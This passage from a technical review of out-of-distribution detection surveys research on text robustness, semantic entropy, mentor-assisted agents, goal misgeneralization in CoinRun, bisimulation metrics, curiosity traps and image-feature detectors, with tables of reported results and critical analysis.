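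| Training | Prediction changes after synonyms | Prediction stays after an antonym |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| With synonyms only | 11% | 63% |
| With synonyms and antonyms | 26% | 34% |

Training with synonyms alone made the model more stable under rewording but more likely to miss a reversal of meaning, which matches what Tramèr and colleagues found with altered digits. The balanced method moves the features of a sentence and its synonym version closer together and moves those of the antonym version away. It reduced both errors compared with ordinary training, and accuracy stayed at about 84 per cent, so the trade-off is not fixed. However, it protected less against synonyms than synonym-only training did, and it requires someone to list in advance which changes preserve the meaning and which reverse it. These lists are imperfect because some antonyms leave the right answer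 unchanged.

### Distance awareness in a chatbot

In their experiment with BERT, Liu and colleagues used chatbot requests from CLINC, a collection with 150 training sentences for each known type of request and 1,500 requests of no known type. Their theory assumes a metric based on similarity of meaning, but their method uses Euclidean distance between BERT's features and never computes how similar two sentences are in meaning.

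In the 2020 results, spectral normalisation alone raised ordinary BERT's AUROC from 0.897 to 0.922, the Gaussian-process output layer alone raised it to 0.941, and the two together raised it to 0.969. The Gaussian-process layer thus contributed more than spectral normalisation, which constrains the features.

The method relies on BERT to place unknown requests far from known ones. The constraint does not guarantee a lower bound on distances, because the single layer that Liu and colleagues constrained does not add its output to an unchanged input. Unknown requests usually involve new topics and new words, so success on CLINC is weak evidence that the method would detect a familiar request whose meaning had been reversed by changing one word.

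### New topics and new styles

A text can also be unfamiliar because its style or genre is new. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) call this background shift, the textual form of covariate shift, and compare it with semantic shift. They tested two scores, the classifier's confidence in its most probable class and perplexity. Neither is a feature distance. Low confidence indicates novelty. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to the words of a text. If every word has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and if each has a probability of 0.01, it is 100.

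| Training texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | Other news topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four encyclopaedia classes | Ten other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Covariate | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | Covariate | 0.987 | 0.575 |

Confidence detected new classes better, and perplexity detected new styles and genres better in all but one of 12 comparisons. This is because confidence depends mainly on the words that separate the known classes, while perplexity depends on every word. But perplexity can make a strange text look familiar if the text repeats phrases, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

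Detecting a new style is useful only if the style causes errors. The classifier trained on short film reviews classified 94 per cent of business reviews correctly, slightly more than for film reviews, so a perplexity alarm would reject texts that the classifier handles well. The alarm would be justified for a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, because its accuracy fell from 90 to 68 per cent on texts from a different source.

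A score based on a network's internal features can also be more sensitive to style. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) scores a text by how smoothly its features change from one layer to the next. This method beat all the others tested at detecting a change of genre but did less well on new classes.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, avoids measuring distances between texts. A language model answers the same question several times, and a second model checks which answers imply each other. Answers that imply each other in both directions form one group. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

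−Σ p log p,

summed over the groups.

Suppose that, of ten answers to a question about the capital of France, four are "Paris", three are "It's Paris" and three are "The capital is Paris". Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.09, using natural logarithms. Grouping the answers by meaning gives a semantic entropy of 0. If five answers were Paris and five were Lyon, the semantic entropy would be 0.69. If the second model judged them correctly, it would put the polar bear headline and its paraphrase in one group and the negation in another.

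This entropy measures how much a model's answers disagree, not how novel the question is. A request to name any European capital is familiar, but it can produce many different answers and so a high entropy. If a model answers "Madrid" every time someone asks what is not the capital of Spain, its answers have an entropy of 0, however unusual the question is.

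## Whether distance between states tells an agent that it is somewhere new

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. It may need to recognise an unfamiliar state before it acts, because some mistakes, such as crashing a car, cannot be corrected afterwards the way a wrong answer to a factual question can. Many agents see through a camera, so the difficulties with distances between images also apply to them. But researchers can also define a distance between states by their consequences, meaning the rewards and further states they lead to, without comparing pixels.

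### An agent that asks a mentor

Trial and error fails when a single mistake is permanent. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give an example with two actions: one leads to high reward forever, and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither cannot tell which is which, and it gets only one attempt. They therefore give the agent a mentor, such as a human driver who can take over, and let the agent ask what the mentor would do in the current state.

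At each step, the agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to work out which action it would take on its own. It then measures the distance from its current state to the nearest of the earlier unfamiliar states in its memory where the mentor chose that action. If this distance is greater than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and stores the state with that action. Otherwise it usually acts alone, but it occasionally asks at random to give the learning algorithm more examples.

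Suppose ε is 0.5 and the agent intends to turn left. In its memory, the mentor turned right in a state 0.1 away and left in a state 2 away. The agent still asks the mentor, because the mentor did not turn left in any remembered state within ε. Whether a state counts as new therefore depends on the action the agent intends, unlike the scores for images and texts, which depend only on the input.

The method relies on an assumption called local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s avoids a catastrophe, meaning an error that nothing can repair, and let π(s) be the mentor's action in s. For some constant L and all pairs of states,

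|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

The left side is the change in safety when an agent in state s uses the answer the mentor gave in s′. If L is 0.1 and the states are 0.5 apart, using that answer changes the probability of avoiding a catastrophe by at most 0.05.

Plaut and colleagues measure success by regret, the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. They prove that as the number of steps, T, grows, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question both approach 0, even with infinitely many possible states and irreversible errors. This result requires the assumption to hold for the probabilities of the next state as well.

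The proof also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that can be learned from examples. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that without such a restriction, every algorithm either constantly asks for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Even with a learnable policy, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general without local generalization.

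### How the encoding decides what is similar

States can be encoded as numbers in different ways, and whether the inequality holds depends on the encoding. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays. Two otherwise similar spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so the mentor's answer about one is a good guide to the other. But suppose the risk jumps for any spot larger than 3 mm. If the encoding records size in millimetres, two spots on either side of 3 mm can be arbitrarily close yet need different treatments, so no value of L is large enough. A better encoding would place them far apart.

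Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent does not need to know this encoding or the value of L, as long as it can find the distance to the nearest relevant state. However, the method for computing that distance must already reflect the jump at 3 mm before the mentor has answered any question about a spot of 3.1 mm.

The inequality does provide a test of which invariances are safe. If an encoding h gives two states the same features, the right side is 0, so the mentor's answer in one state must be exactly as safe in the other. An encoding may therefore merge two hospital rooms with different wallpaper, but not a patient with a normal reading and a patient with an extreme one if the first patient's treatment would harm the second.

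### The price of irrelevant dimensions

Merging states that need the same answer also reduces the number of questions the agent asks. If the encoding has n coordinates, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions over T steps both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The table shows what this means for a million steps.

| T = 1,000,000 | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
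| Power term in the bounds | about 32,000 | about 534,000 |
| Chance of a random question at each step | 3% | 53% |
| Threshold ε | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Factor by which T must grow to halve the power term per step | 16 | about 4.2 million |

The power term gives only the order of an upper bound on the number of questions, but the chance of a random question is an actual setting of the algorithm. With ten coordinates, the agent asks at random in more than half of all steps, in addition to its questions about unfamiliar states. Plaut and colleagues call the bound's growth "only barely sublinear" and attribute it to the number of questions needed to cover a space with many dimensions. They note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for environments where every error is recoverable, which suggests that the growth comes from the number of dimensions rather than from the risk of errors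 that can't be undone.

If only one of the ten coordinates affects the right action, an encoding that drops the other nine reduces n from 10 to 1 and still satisfies the inequality. Invariance can therefore make a distance-aware agent practical. But if one of the dropped coordinates matters, two states that need different actions are at distance 0, and the agent will use the wrong answer without asking. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs exact distances, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that collecting examples in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

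### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe the learned rule as "move right", which an agent can follow without recognising a coin.

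In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help from a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. When the first agent asked, the mentor chose its next action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods when they asked for help on the same share of steps, since an agent that asks more often naturally does better.

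They first tried five scores based on the agent's probabilities for its possible actions, such as the highest probability and the entropy. The agent asked for help when a score was unusual compared with its values in training. The agent did better with any of the five scores than it did acting alone, with no significant difference between them. But these scores measure how unsure the agent is about what to do, and it was confident about running right, so it rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. It asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin.

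Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to gather the representations of familiar inputs into a tight ball and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. They applied it separately to the raw game images and to the features from the agent's second-to-last layer. Using the raw images barely improved on the action-based scores, but using the features did clearly better.

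Asking the mentor for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, worked much better than the action-based scores and about as well as the distance-based ones. Random questions are spread over the whole level, so the mentor can steer the agent towards the coin before it runs past. The feature-based detector also asked throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its questions and the appearance of a coin in the middle, so its success is not evidence that it recognised the new situation. Comparing it only with an agent that never asks would not have revealed this, because almost any well-timed help improves the result.

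To find out how much better a strategy for asking for help could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels. Each policy decided at every step whether the agent or the mentor should act. One received the game images and the other the agent's features.

| Input to the policy | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game images | 11.4% | 0% |
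| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both policies did far better than all other methods, and better than the mentor playing alone. The policy with images asked for help when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy with features asked mainly near ledges, where the mentor could choose how far to jump. Coins often lay on ledges in these levels, so help there could lead to a coin even if the policy did not represent coins.

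Distance failed for different reasons on the raw images and on the features. The raw images contain the coin, but Trinh and colleagues suggest that it covers too few pixels to stand out from changing backgrounds and monsters. The small patch on a road sign exposed the same weakness. The features should suppress those backgrounds, but they seem to have lost the coin too. In training, the coin was always at the end, so the agent only had to run right.

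### Whether the features really omit the coin

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not capture the coin's existence. Their evidence is suggestive, since the policy that received the features was trained with rewards for reaching coins and still relied on ledges. But a policy can fail to use information that its input contains. Asking near ledges worked well, so training may have put little pressure on the policy to find a weak signal about the coin.

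The asking rates are also hard to interpret. If the policy asks near ledges and coins often lie on ledges, it should ask more often when a coin is present, yet it asked less than half as often. The two groups of frames may differ in other ways, such as how far the agent has run. The features may also actually respond to the coin.

Langosco and colleagues' results fit this second possibility. They calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it less often, even when every training level had the coin at the end. Some information about the coin therefore probably affected the agents' actions, although Trinh and colleagues tested different networks.

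*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent that searches for cheese but often heads for the corner where the cheese used to be. Even so, the paper found parts of the network that track the cheese's actual location. *Understanding RL Vision* examined a trained CoinRun agent's network directly and identified features that detect various objects in the game.

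A similar examination could settle whether the features learned by Trinh and colleagues' agent represent the coin. One method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the features whether a coin is on the screen. If the probe succeeds on new levels where ledges and position don't predict whether a coin is present, the features contain information about the coin. If it fails, and more flexible probes fail too, the case that the features omit the coin becomes much stronger.

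Even if a probe can detect the coin from the features, a distance score may not, because a classifier can give a large weight to a tiny difference that barely changes the Euclidean distance. Researchers could therefore also take pairs of frames that differ only in the coin and compare the distance between their features with the typical distance between frames. Deep SVDD would need the same test, because it passes the features through another network that pulls familiar inputs together and may discard information about the coin.

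A larger study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), supports a weaker version of the claim. It compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and robot tasks. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Scores based on the agent's outputs beat Deep SVDD in ten environments. For policies trained on the test tasks, including raw observations worked better than using only the agent's features or action probabilities in 15 of the 19. Danesh and colleagues infer that agents trained only to act alone do not acquire uncertainty information that is useful and easy to extract, which leaves open whether the information is missing or just hard to extract.

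Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. Those levels make the reward depend on the coin's position, so representing that position helps the agent. To include such levels, though, the designer has to foresee that the coin might move.

Without a mentor, an agent that detects a new state must also work out how to act in it. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) studied simulated robots that use camera input under changed conditions. The changes could be clearly separable in the network's features without the robots acting any better. In one case, the system chose between possible corrections with an accuracy of 0.78, but such accuracy did not guarantee better control.

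### A distance based on consequences

Instead of comparing what two states look like, one can compare what follows from them. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, do this with bisimulation distance. Two states are close if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to similar states. For rewards r and distributions of next states P, the distance is

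d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [c_R · |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c_T · W(P(s, a), P(s′, a))].

The constants c_R and c_T weight immediate rewards and later consequences. W is the smallest total needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability p from state x to state y adds p · d(x, y) to the total. The definition of d refers to itself, but one can compute d by setting all distances to 0 and applying the formula repeatedly until they converge.

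Suppose a warehouse robot's only action is to drive on. A charging dock gives a reward of 1 at every step and a dead end gives 0, and the robot stays forever in whichever one it reaches. Corridor A leads to the dock with a probability of 0.5 and corridor B with a probability of 0.6. Each corridor otherwise leads to the dead end, and the corridors themselves give no reward. In this example, c_R is 0.1 and c_T is 0.9.

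The distance between the dock and the dead end starts at 0, rises to 0.1, then to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and converges to 1. The corridors earn the same immediate reward, and their next-state distributions differ by a probability of 0.1 shifted between the dock and the dead end, so the corridors are 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 apart. Corridor A and the dead end are 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45 apart.

Painting one corridor red or hanging a flickering screen in it does not change these distances. Bisimulation distance therefore combines distance awareness with invariance to anything that does not affect current or future rewards. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) gives the example of a coffee-pouring robot, for which the colour of the walls and the pattern on the mug hardly matter.

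This distance also comes close to what an agent that asks a mentor for help needs. If the discount factor is at most c_T, the long-run value of any action differs by at most d/c_R between two states that are d apart. Taking the best action for one state in the other therefore gives a long-run value at most 2d/c_R below the best available there. If the mentor is optimal, this is a form of local generalization that applies to reward instead of safety.

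But the reward has to include everything that matters. Suppose a third corridor also leads to the dock with probability 0.5, but has a sleeping cat on the floor. If the reward depends only on charging and the cat does not slow the robot down, this corridor is at distance 0 from corridor A, whether or not the robot runs over the cat. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing information unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent has not seen.

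Computing the distance to a new state also requires knowing which rewards and states will follow from it, and an agent in unfamiliar surroundings does not know this. Under CoinRun's true reward, a coin in the middle of a level is far from an empty patch of floor because touching the coin earns 10 points. An agent that has only found coins at the wall has no experience from which to estimate that distance.

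### When rewards are rare

Large networks usually learn a version of the distance that considers only the actions the agent currently takes, because checking every possible action is too expensive. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that no two states can then be further apart than

c_R/(1 − c_T) × the largest difference in expected reward between any two states.

Before the agent has found its first reward, this difference is 0, so all distances are 0. The original distance does not collapse this way, because it also includes actions the agent has not chosen. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) gives a related theorem for a learned distance, in which the network can map every state to the same features if the reward is always 0.

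The distances can be close to zero even after the agent has found some rewards. Under simplifying assumptions, including predictable transitions, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that the average distance equals c_R/(1 − c_T) times the average difference in reward. With the constants above, that factor is 1, so the average distance is 0.5 if half of the states visited give a reward of 1, and about 0.02 if one in a hundred does. This large-scale feature collapse happens early in training, when the agent most needs to distinguish new states from ones it has visited.

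Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add two sources of information that do not depend on the task's reward. They train the features to predict which action led from one state to the next, so the features keep information about whatever the agent can influence. They also reward the agent for reaching states that it predicted badly. With these changes and a limit on the size of the features, the agent solved tasks with rare rewards and distracting noise on which the earlier method failed.

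In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use predicted rewards instead of actual ones in their distance between states. Their network predicts a Gaussian distribution of rewards for each state, and the distance compares random draws from these distributions. They set a minimum standard deviation so that the draws differ even where all real rewards are 0. They prove that the largest expected distance stays above 0.

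However, this guarantee does not make the distances informative. If two states have the same predicted mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, their draws differ by about 0.11 on average, whether the states are two nearly identical corridors or two unrelated rooms. Any useful ordering has to come from differences in the predicted rewards or next states. Liang and colleagues predict the reward over several coming steps, which helps because a state shortly before a reward then differs from one far away.

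They also use their distance to encourage exploration, by rewarding the agent for moving further from an average of its recent experience. The method outperformed earlier ones in simulated mazes and robot tasks. But distance from an average has the same flaw as Liu and colleagues' definition of distance awareness, because an unvisited state halfway between two groups of familiar states can count as familiar.

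### Exploration and random noise

An agent that asks for help avoids acting alone in unfamiliar states, but an agent that explores seeks them out. Designers often add a novelty bonus to the task's reward so that, for example, an agent in a maze keeps searching until it finds the exit. If the score used to calculate the bonus responds to irrelevant differences between states, the agent will pursue those differences.

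In the standard example, an agent that receives a bonus for prediction errors can watch random static on a television indefinitely without learning anything. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) explains that such a bonus does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so it rewards static as if the agent could learn to predict it.

Distance to remembered states, which Hou and colleagues list among the existing bonuses, can fail in the same way. Suppose the screen shows pictures made of 100 squares, each randomly black or white. After the agent has seen a thousand pictures, the next one typically differs from the nearest of them in about a third of the squares. After a million, it differs in about a quarter. A bonus based on the distance between raw images therefore hardly falls, whereas the bonus for an ordinary room drops to 0 once the agent has seen it. An agent that asks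 a mentor whenever this distance exceeds a low threshold would keep asking about the static.

The trap is especially strong when the agent can produce the noise itself. *CIG* (2026) tests this by giving agents an action that changes part of what they see. In one maze, the agent can recolour the walls any number of times without moving. It controls when the colours change but not which colours appear, so no model can predict the new pixels.

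Another common bonus comes from random network distillation, or RND, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of a fixed random network. The imitation error is higher on unfamiliar inputs, so it serves as the novelty score. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that RND has the same problem when it receives the pixels of the random screen. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with RND spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy screen as an agent trained to reach a given goal. The RND agent visited 91 per cent of all states, including the extra ones created by the noise, compared with 36 per cent for the other agent. The noise harmed task performance less than these figures suggest, lowering success by about 11 per cent for the RND agent and 8 per cent for the other.

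Hou and colleagues reward learning progress instead of novelty. One network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

log(expected earlier error) − log(current error),

in simplified notation. If practice reduces the error in a new room from 0.2 to 0.1, the bonus is 0.69. If the error on the static stays at 0.25, the bonus is 0. In their experiments, this agent explored more of a three-dimensional maze than agents with earlier bonuses and scored higher in Atari video games.

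The expected error matters because a single measurement can fluctuate by chance. *Curiosity-Critic* tested an older method that rewards the fall in error after each update. An agent using this method still earned rewards from random fluctuations in the noisy region, and late in training it spent only 32 per cent of its time in the predictable region.

Learning progress filters out what the agent cannot learn, but not what is useless to learn. An agent would keep watching the same long film on repeat until it could predict every scene. The agent can also measure learning progress only after it has visited a state and learned from it. The measure can therefore guide exploration where mistakes do little harm, but it gives no warning before the agent first enters a state it can never leave.

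## Whether feature distance detects new meaning or changed appearance

Researchers often test a detector trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, with photographs of house numbers. The house numbers belong to new classes, but they also differ from CIFAR-10 images in colour, framing and sharpness. The detector could therefore achieve a high AUROC by responding to the semantic shift, the covariate shift or both.

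### Passing the test on style alone

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that a detector can pass such a test using appearance alone. They trained a small network on MNIST digits and recorded only the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer filter's responses to an image. These statistics mainly reflect style, such as contrast, and contain little information about which digit or object the image shows. They then scored each image by how unusual its statistics were. This score separated MNIST digits from notMNIST, a collection of printed letters, with an AUROC of 0.998, and none of the four established detectors in the comparison did better.

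The researchers then proposed full-spectrum detection, in which known classes still count as familiar when their appearance changes. They added handwritten digits from another collection and photographs of house numbers to the familiar images. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the letters. The energy score combines all the class scores before softmax.

| Score | Only MNIST digits count as familiar | All digits count as familiar |
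|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.888 | 0.325 |
| Energy | 0.997 | 0.255 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.884 | 0.791 |
| Feature density with style removed | 0.995 | 0.967 |

The restyled digits made up 78 per cent of the familiar images, and an AUROC against a mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs against its parts. So if energy still separated the letters from the MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.997, its AUROC against the restyled digits was only about 0.04. In about 96 per cent of pairs of a letter and a restyled digit, the letter would have had the more familiar score.

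The last row is Yang, Zhou and Liu's own score. It subtracts the log density of the style statistics from the log density of the final features, assuming that style and meaning vary independently. The subtraction removes useful evidence when new objects also look different. In the ordinary test, the score detected photographs of textures with an AUROC of 0.773, while the four established detectors all exceeded 0.99.

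### New classes in a familiar style

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) instead changes the classes and keeps the appearance as constant as possible. The 1,000 standard ImageNet classes belong to a larger collection whose makers gathered all the images in the same way. *ImageNet-OOD* uses 31,807 images from 637 other classes in that collection.

Deciding which classes were new took a lot of work. "Frozen dessert" is a separate class from "ice cream" but contains pictures of ice cream, and people can hardly tell violas from violins in photographs. Even when two labels clearly differ, it can be unclear whether a class is new. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is then arguably a familiar animal with a new appearance. The researchers removed such cases, along with all classes of living things, so their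 test does not measure how well a detector recognises a new species.

The table gives the average AUROC in detecting new classes for five of the nine scores tested on 13 convolutional networks. In the second column, the new classes come from a different photo collection, and in the last column, the familiar images are sketches of known classes.

| Score | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet | Other collection against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
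|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.798 | 0.846 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.876 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.889 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.760 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.760 | 0.263 |

ViM combines the class scores with a measure of how far the features depart from the main directions of the training features. It beat softmax confidence by 0.043 on the other photo collection, but this lead disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. Each of the five scores rated a sketch of a known object as more novel than a photograph of a new object in most pairs, and the two distance scores did so most often.

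Sketches might be further from ordinary photographs than the new objects are. To allow for this, the researchers selected drawings and other renditions of known classes that were as far from ImageNet as the new-class photographs, measuring distance with a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. Energy, ViM and a related score still detected the renditions better than the new-class photographs. The matching depends on that network's features, which may understate differences in style.

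In one example, ViM scored a photograph of an ostrich as more familiar than 99 per cent of the new-class images. After the researchers zoomed in on the photograph, that figure fell to 61.6 per cent, although the classifier still classified it as an ostrich with 98 per cent confidence.

Some of the scores' sensitivity to changed appearance does not come from training. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky applied the scores to five networks with random weights, for which no image is more familiar than another. The scores still tended to flag blurred images as new and noisy ones as familiar, while detection of new classes stayed close to chance. A detector may therefore respond to blur without having learned what its training data look like.

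### Larger comparisons

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran the full-spectrum test on ImageNet with corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes. On the harder collections of new classes, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 0.10. For softmax confidence, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

Training the network to ignore changes in appearance reduced the problem and, in this comparison, made new classes easier to detect. One score compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. Its full-spectrum AUROC rose from 0.612 on an ordinary network to 0.697 on one trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image. AugMix also improved detection in the standard test.

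Whether feature distance works better than class scores depends on the network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on a convolutional network and on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It used several collections of new classes, including the hand-checked NINCO. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.613 with the convolutional network and 0.864 with the transformer. The largest class score had an AUROC of 0.804 with the convolutional network and 0.724 with the transformer. The poor results for distance on ImageNet-OOD all come from convolutional networks, so they may not apply to transformers.

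Karmacharya and colleagues also proposed a new score based on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to re-express a layer's features as a long list of values, most of them zero. The score is the similarity between an input's list and the average list for its predicted class, averaged over several layers. On the transformer, it raised the mean AUROC for new classes to 0.924, from the best earlier result of 0.894.

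Most of the gain came from collections that also look different from ImageNet. The new score reached 0.986 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.947 for the best earlier method, but on NINCO the two were nearly equal, at 0.873 and 0.872. Earlier layers were best for textures and corrupted images. The last layer was best for both NINCO and artistic renditions of known classes, so choosing a deeper layer does not reliably separate new meaning from new appearance.

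### What the features contain

Li and colleagues asked whether such failures come from the score or the features. In one experiment, they trained a network on the aeroplane, cat and truck images in CIFAR-10. It classified about 95 per cent of test images correctly, but Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'.

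For ImageNet, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses features from the last layer before the output to separate ImageNet images from one OOD collection. They tested it on new images from both. The oracle has a large advantage over an ordinary detector, which never sees labelled OOD examples, but it still made errors on the harder collections. Even with a very large model pre-trained on internet images, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95.

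The features also contained information that the distance score didn't use well. Li and colleagues combined the ImageNet and OOD features, found their main directions of variation, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number performed best. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to those directions raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average.

Dropping directions can help because random variation in the irrelevant ones hides an extreme value in a single direction, as it does for Euclidean distance between images. If new inputs differ by 5 units in one of 640 independent features with a variance of 1, the AUROC is only about 0.69. Keeping only 32 features, including the relevant one, raises it to about 0.95.

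But the relevant directions depend on what is new. For one vision transformer, using the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that collection but worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. Choosing directions this way therefore requires knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

Detection also depends on how distance weights the directions in feature space, and a density model that describes the familiar data more accurately can be a worse detector. With a convolutional network, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. The resulting density model described ImageNet's features less and less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

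### How far the errors are "irreducible"

The oracle tests only linear separation, so it does not support Li and colleagues' conclusion that its remaining error is irreducible and that no feature-based method can avoid it. Suppose two known classes have features at −1 and +1 on a line, and a new class lies at 0. Any linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, but distance to the nearest class centre separates the new class perfectly. Mahalanobis distance to several centres is not linear either, so the oracle's result is not an upper limit even for the score Li and colleagues study.

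A more flexible classifier, or one that also receives earlier layers, might find differences that the linear one misses. Establishing a true limit would require the best possible classifier of any form, and even then the limit would apply only to that network's features. The result for dogs is even weaker evidence because it comes from a distance score and a two-dimensional plot. It shows that Mahalanobis distance fails on those features, but they may still contain information about dogs.

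The practical conclusion still holds despite this objection. If a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the new class performs poorly, a detector without such examples will probably perform poorly too, unless the new class happens to lie where the detector's distance score is sensitive.

Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty for this purpose. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, a model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes, although unfamiliar inputs still exist. This applies to a model with a fixed number of parameters that the data can determine, such as the linear output layer in their experiment, but not to a Gaussian process with the kernel exp(−d). If noise-free training data fill the interval from −5 to 5, the variance of that process at 8 is still 1 − exp(−6), or more than 0.99. The objection therefore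 concerns a particular way of representing uncertainty and does not refute distance awareness.

### Whether tighter clusters harm detection

Training a network to form tighter class clusters can make new classes easier or harder to detect, depending on what happens to the new inputs. Suppose cats lie within 2 units of their centre, a fox lies 6 units away, and training shrinks the cats' distances tenfold. If the fox's distance also shrinks tenfold, Euclidean distance ranks them as before. If the fox moves to 3 units, it becomes easier to detect, and if it moves to 0.1 units, it looks like an ordinary cat. Jimenez and Katzfuss assume that low variation within classes is a sign of collapse, which implies that tighter clusters should make new classes harder to detect, as in the last case.

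The CIDER method offers a partial test. It trains a network to gather each class around a centre and push the centres apart, then scores each input by its distance to the nearest training examples. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report results for CIDER and for the same type of score on ordinary networks. "Similar" collections are those they class as hard to detect.

| Training data | Similar: ordinary | Similar: CIDER | Dissimilar: ordinary | Dissimilar: CIDER |
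|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.930 | 0.947 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.816 | 0.806 | 0.932 | 0.907 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.711 | 0.690 | 0.902 | 0.922 |

On the full ImageNet, the tighter clusters made dissimilar images easier to detect and similar ones harder, which would happen if training pulled only the similar images into the clusters. The 200-class results do not fit this pattern, and CIDER also changes the distances between classes. The claim that tight clusters harm detection is therefore too general.

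### When everything changes at once

The full-spectrum tests above change the appearance of only the known classes, but a change in weather affects both known and unknown classes. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore applied the same 15 corruptions, including weather effects, blur and noise, to both groups. The table shows AUROCs for a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, averaged over five collections of unknown classes.

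| Score | Clean images | Both groups corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.806 | 0.263 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.759 | 0.378 |
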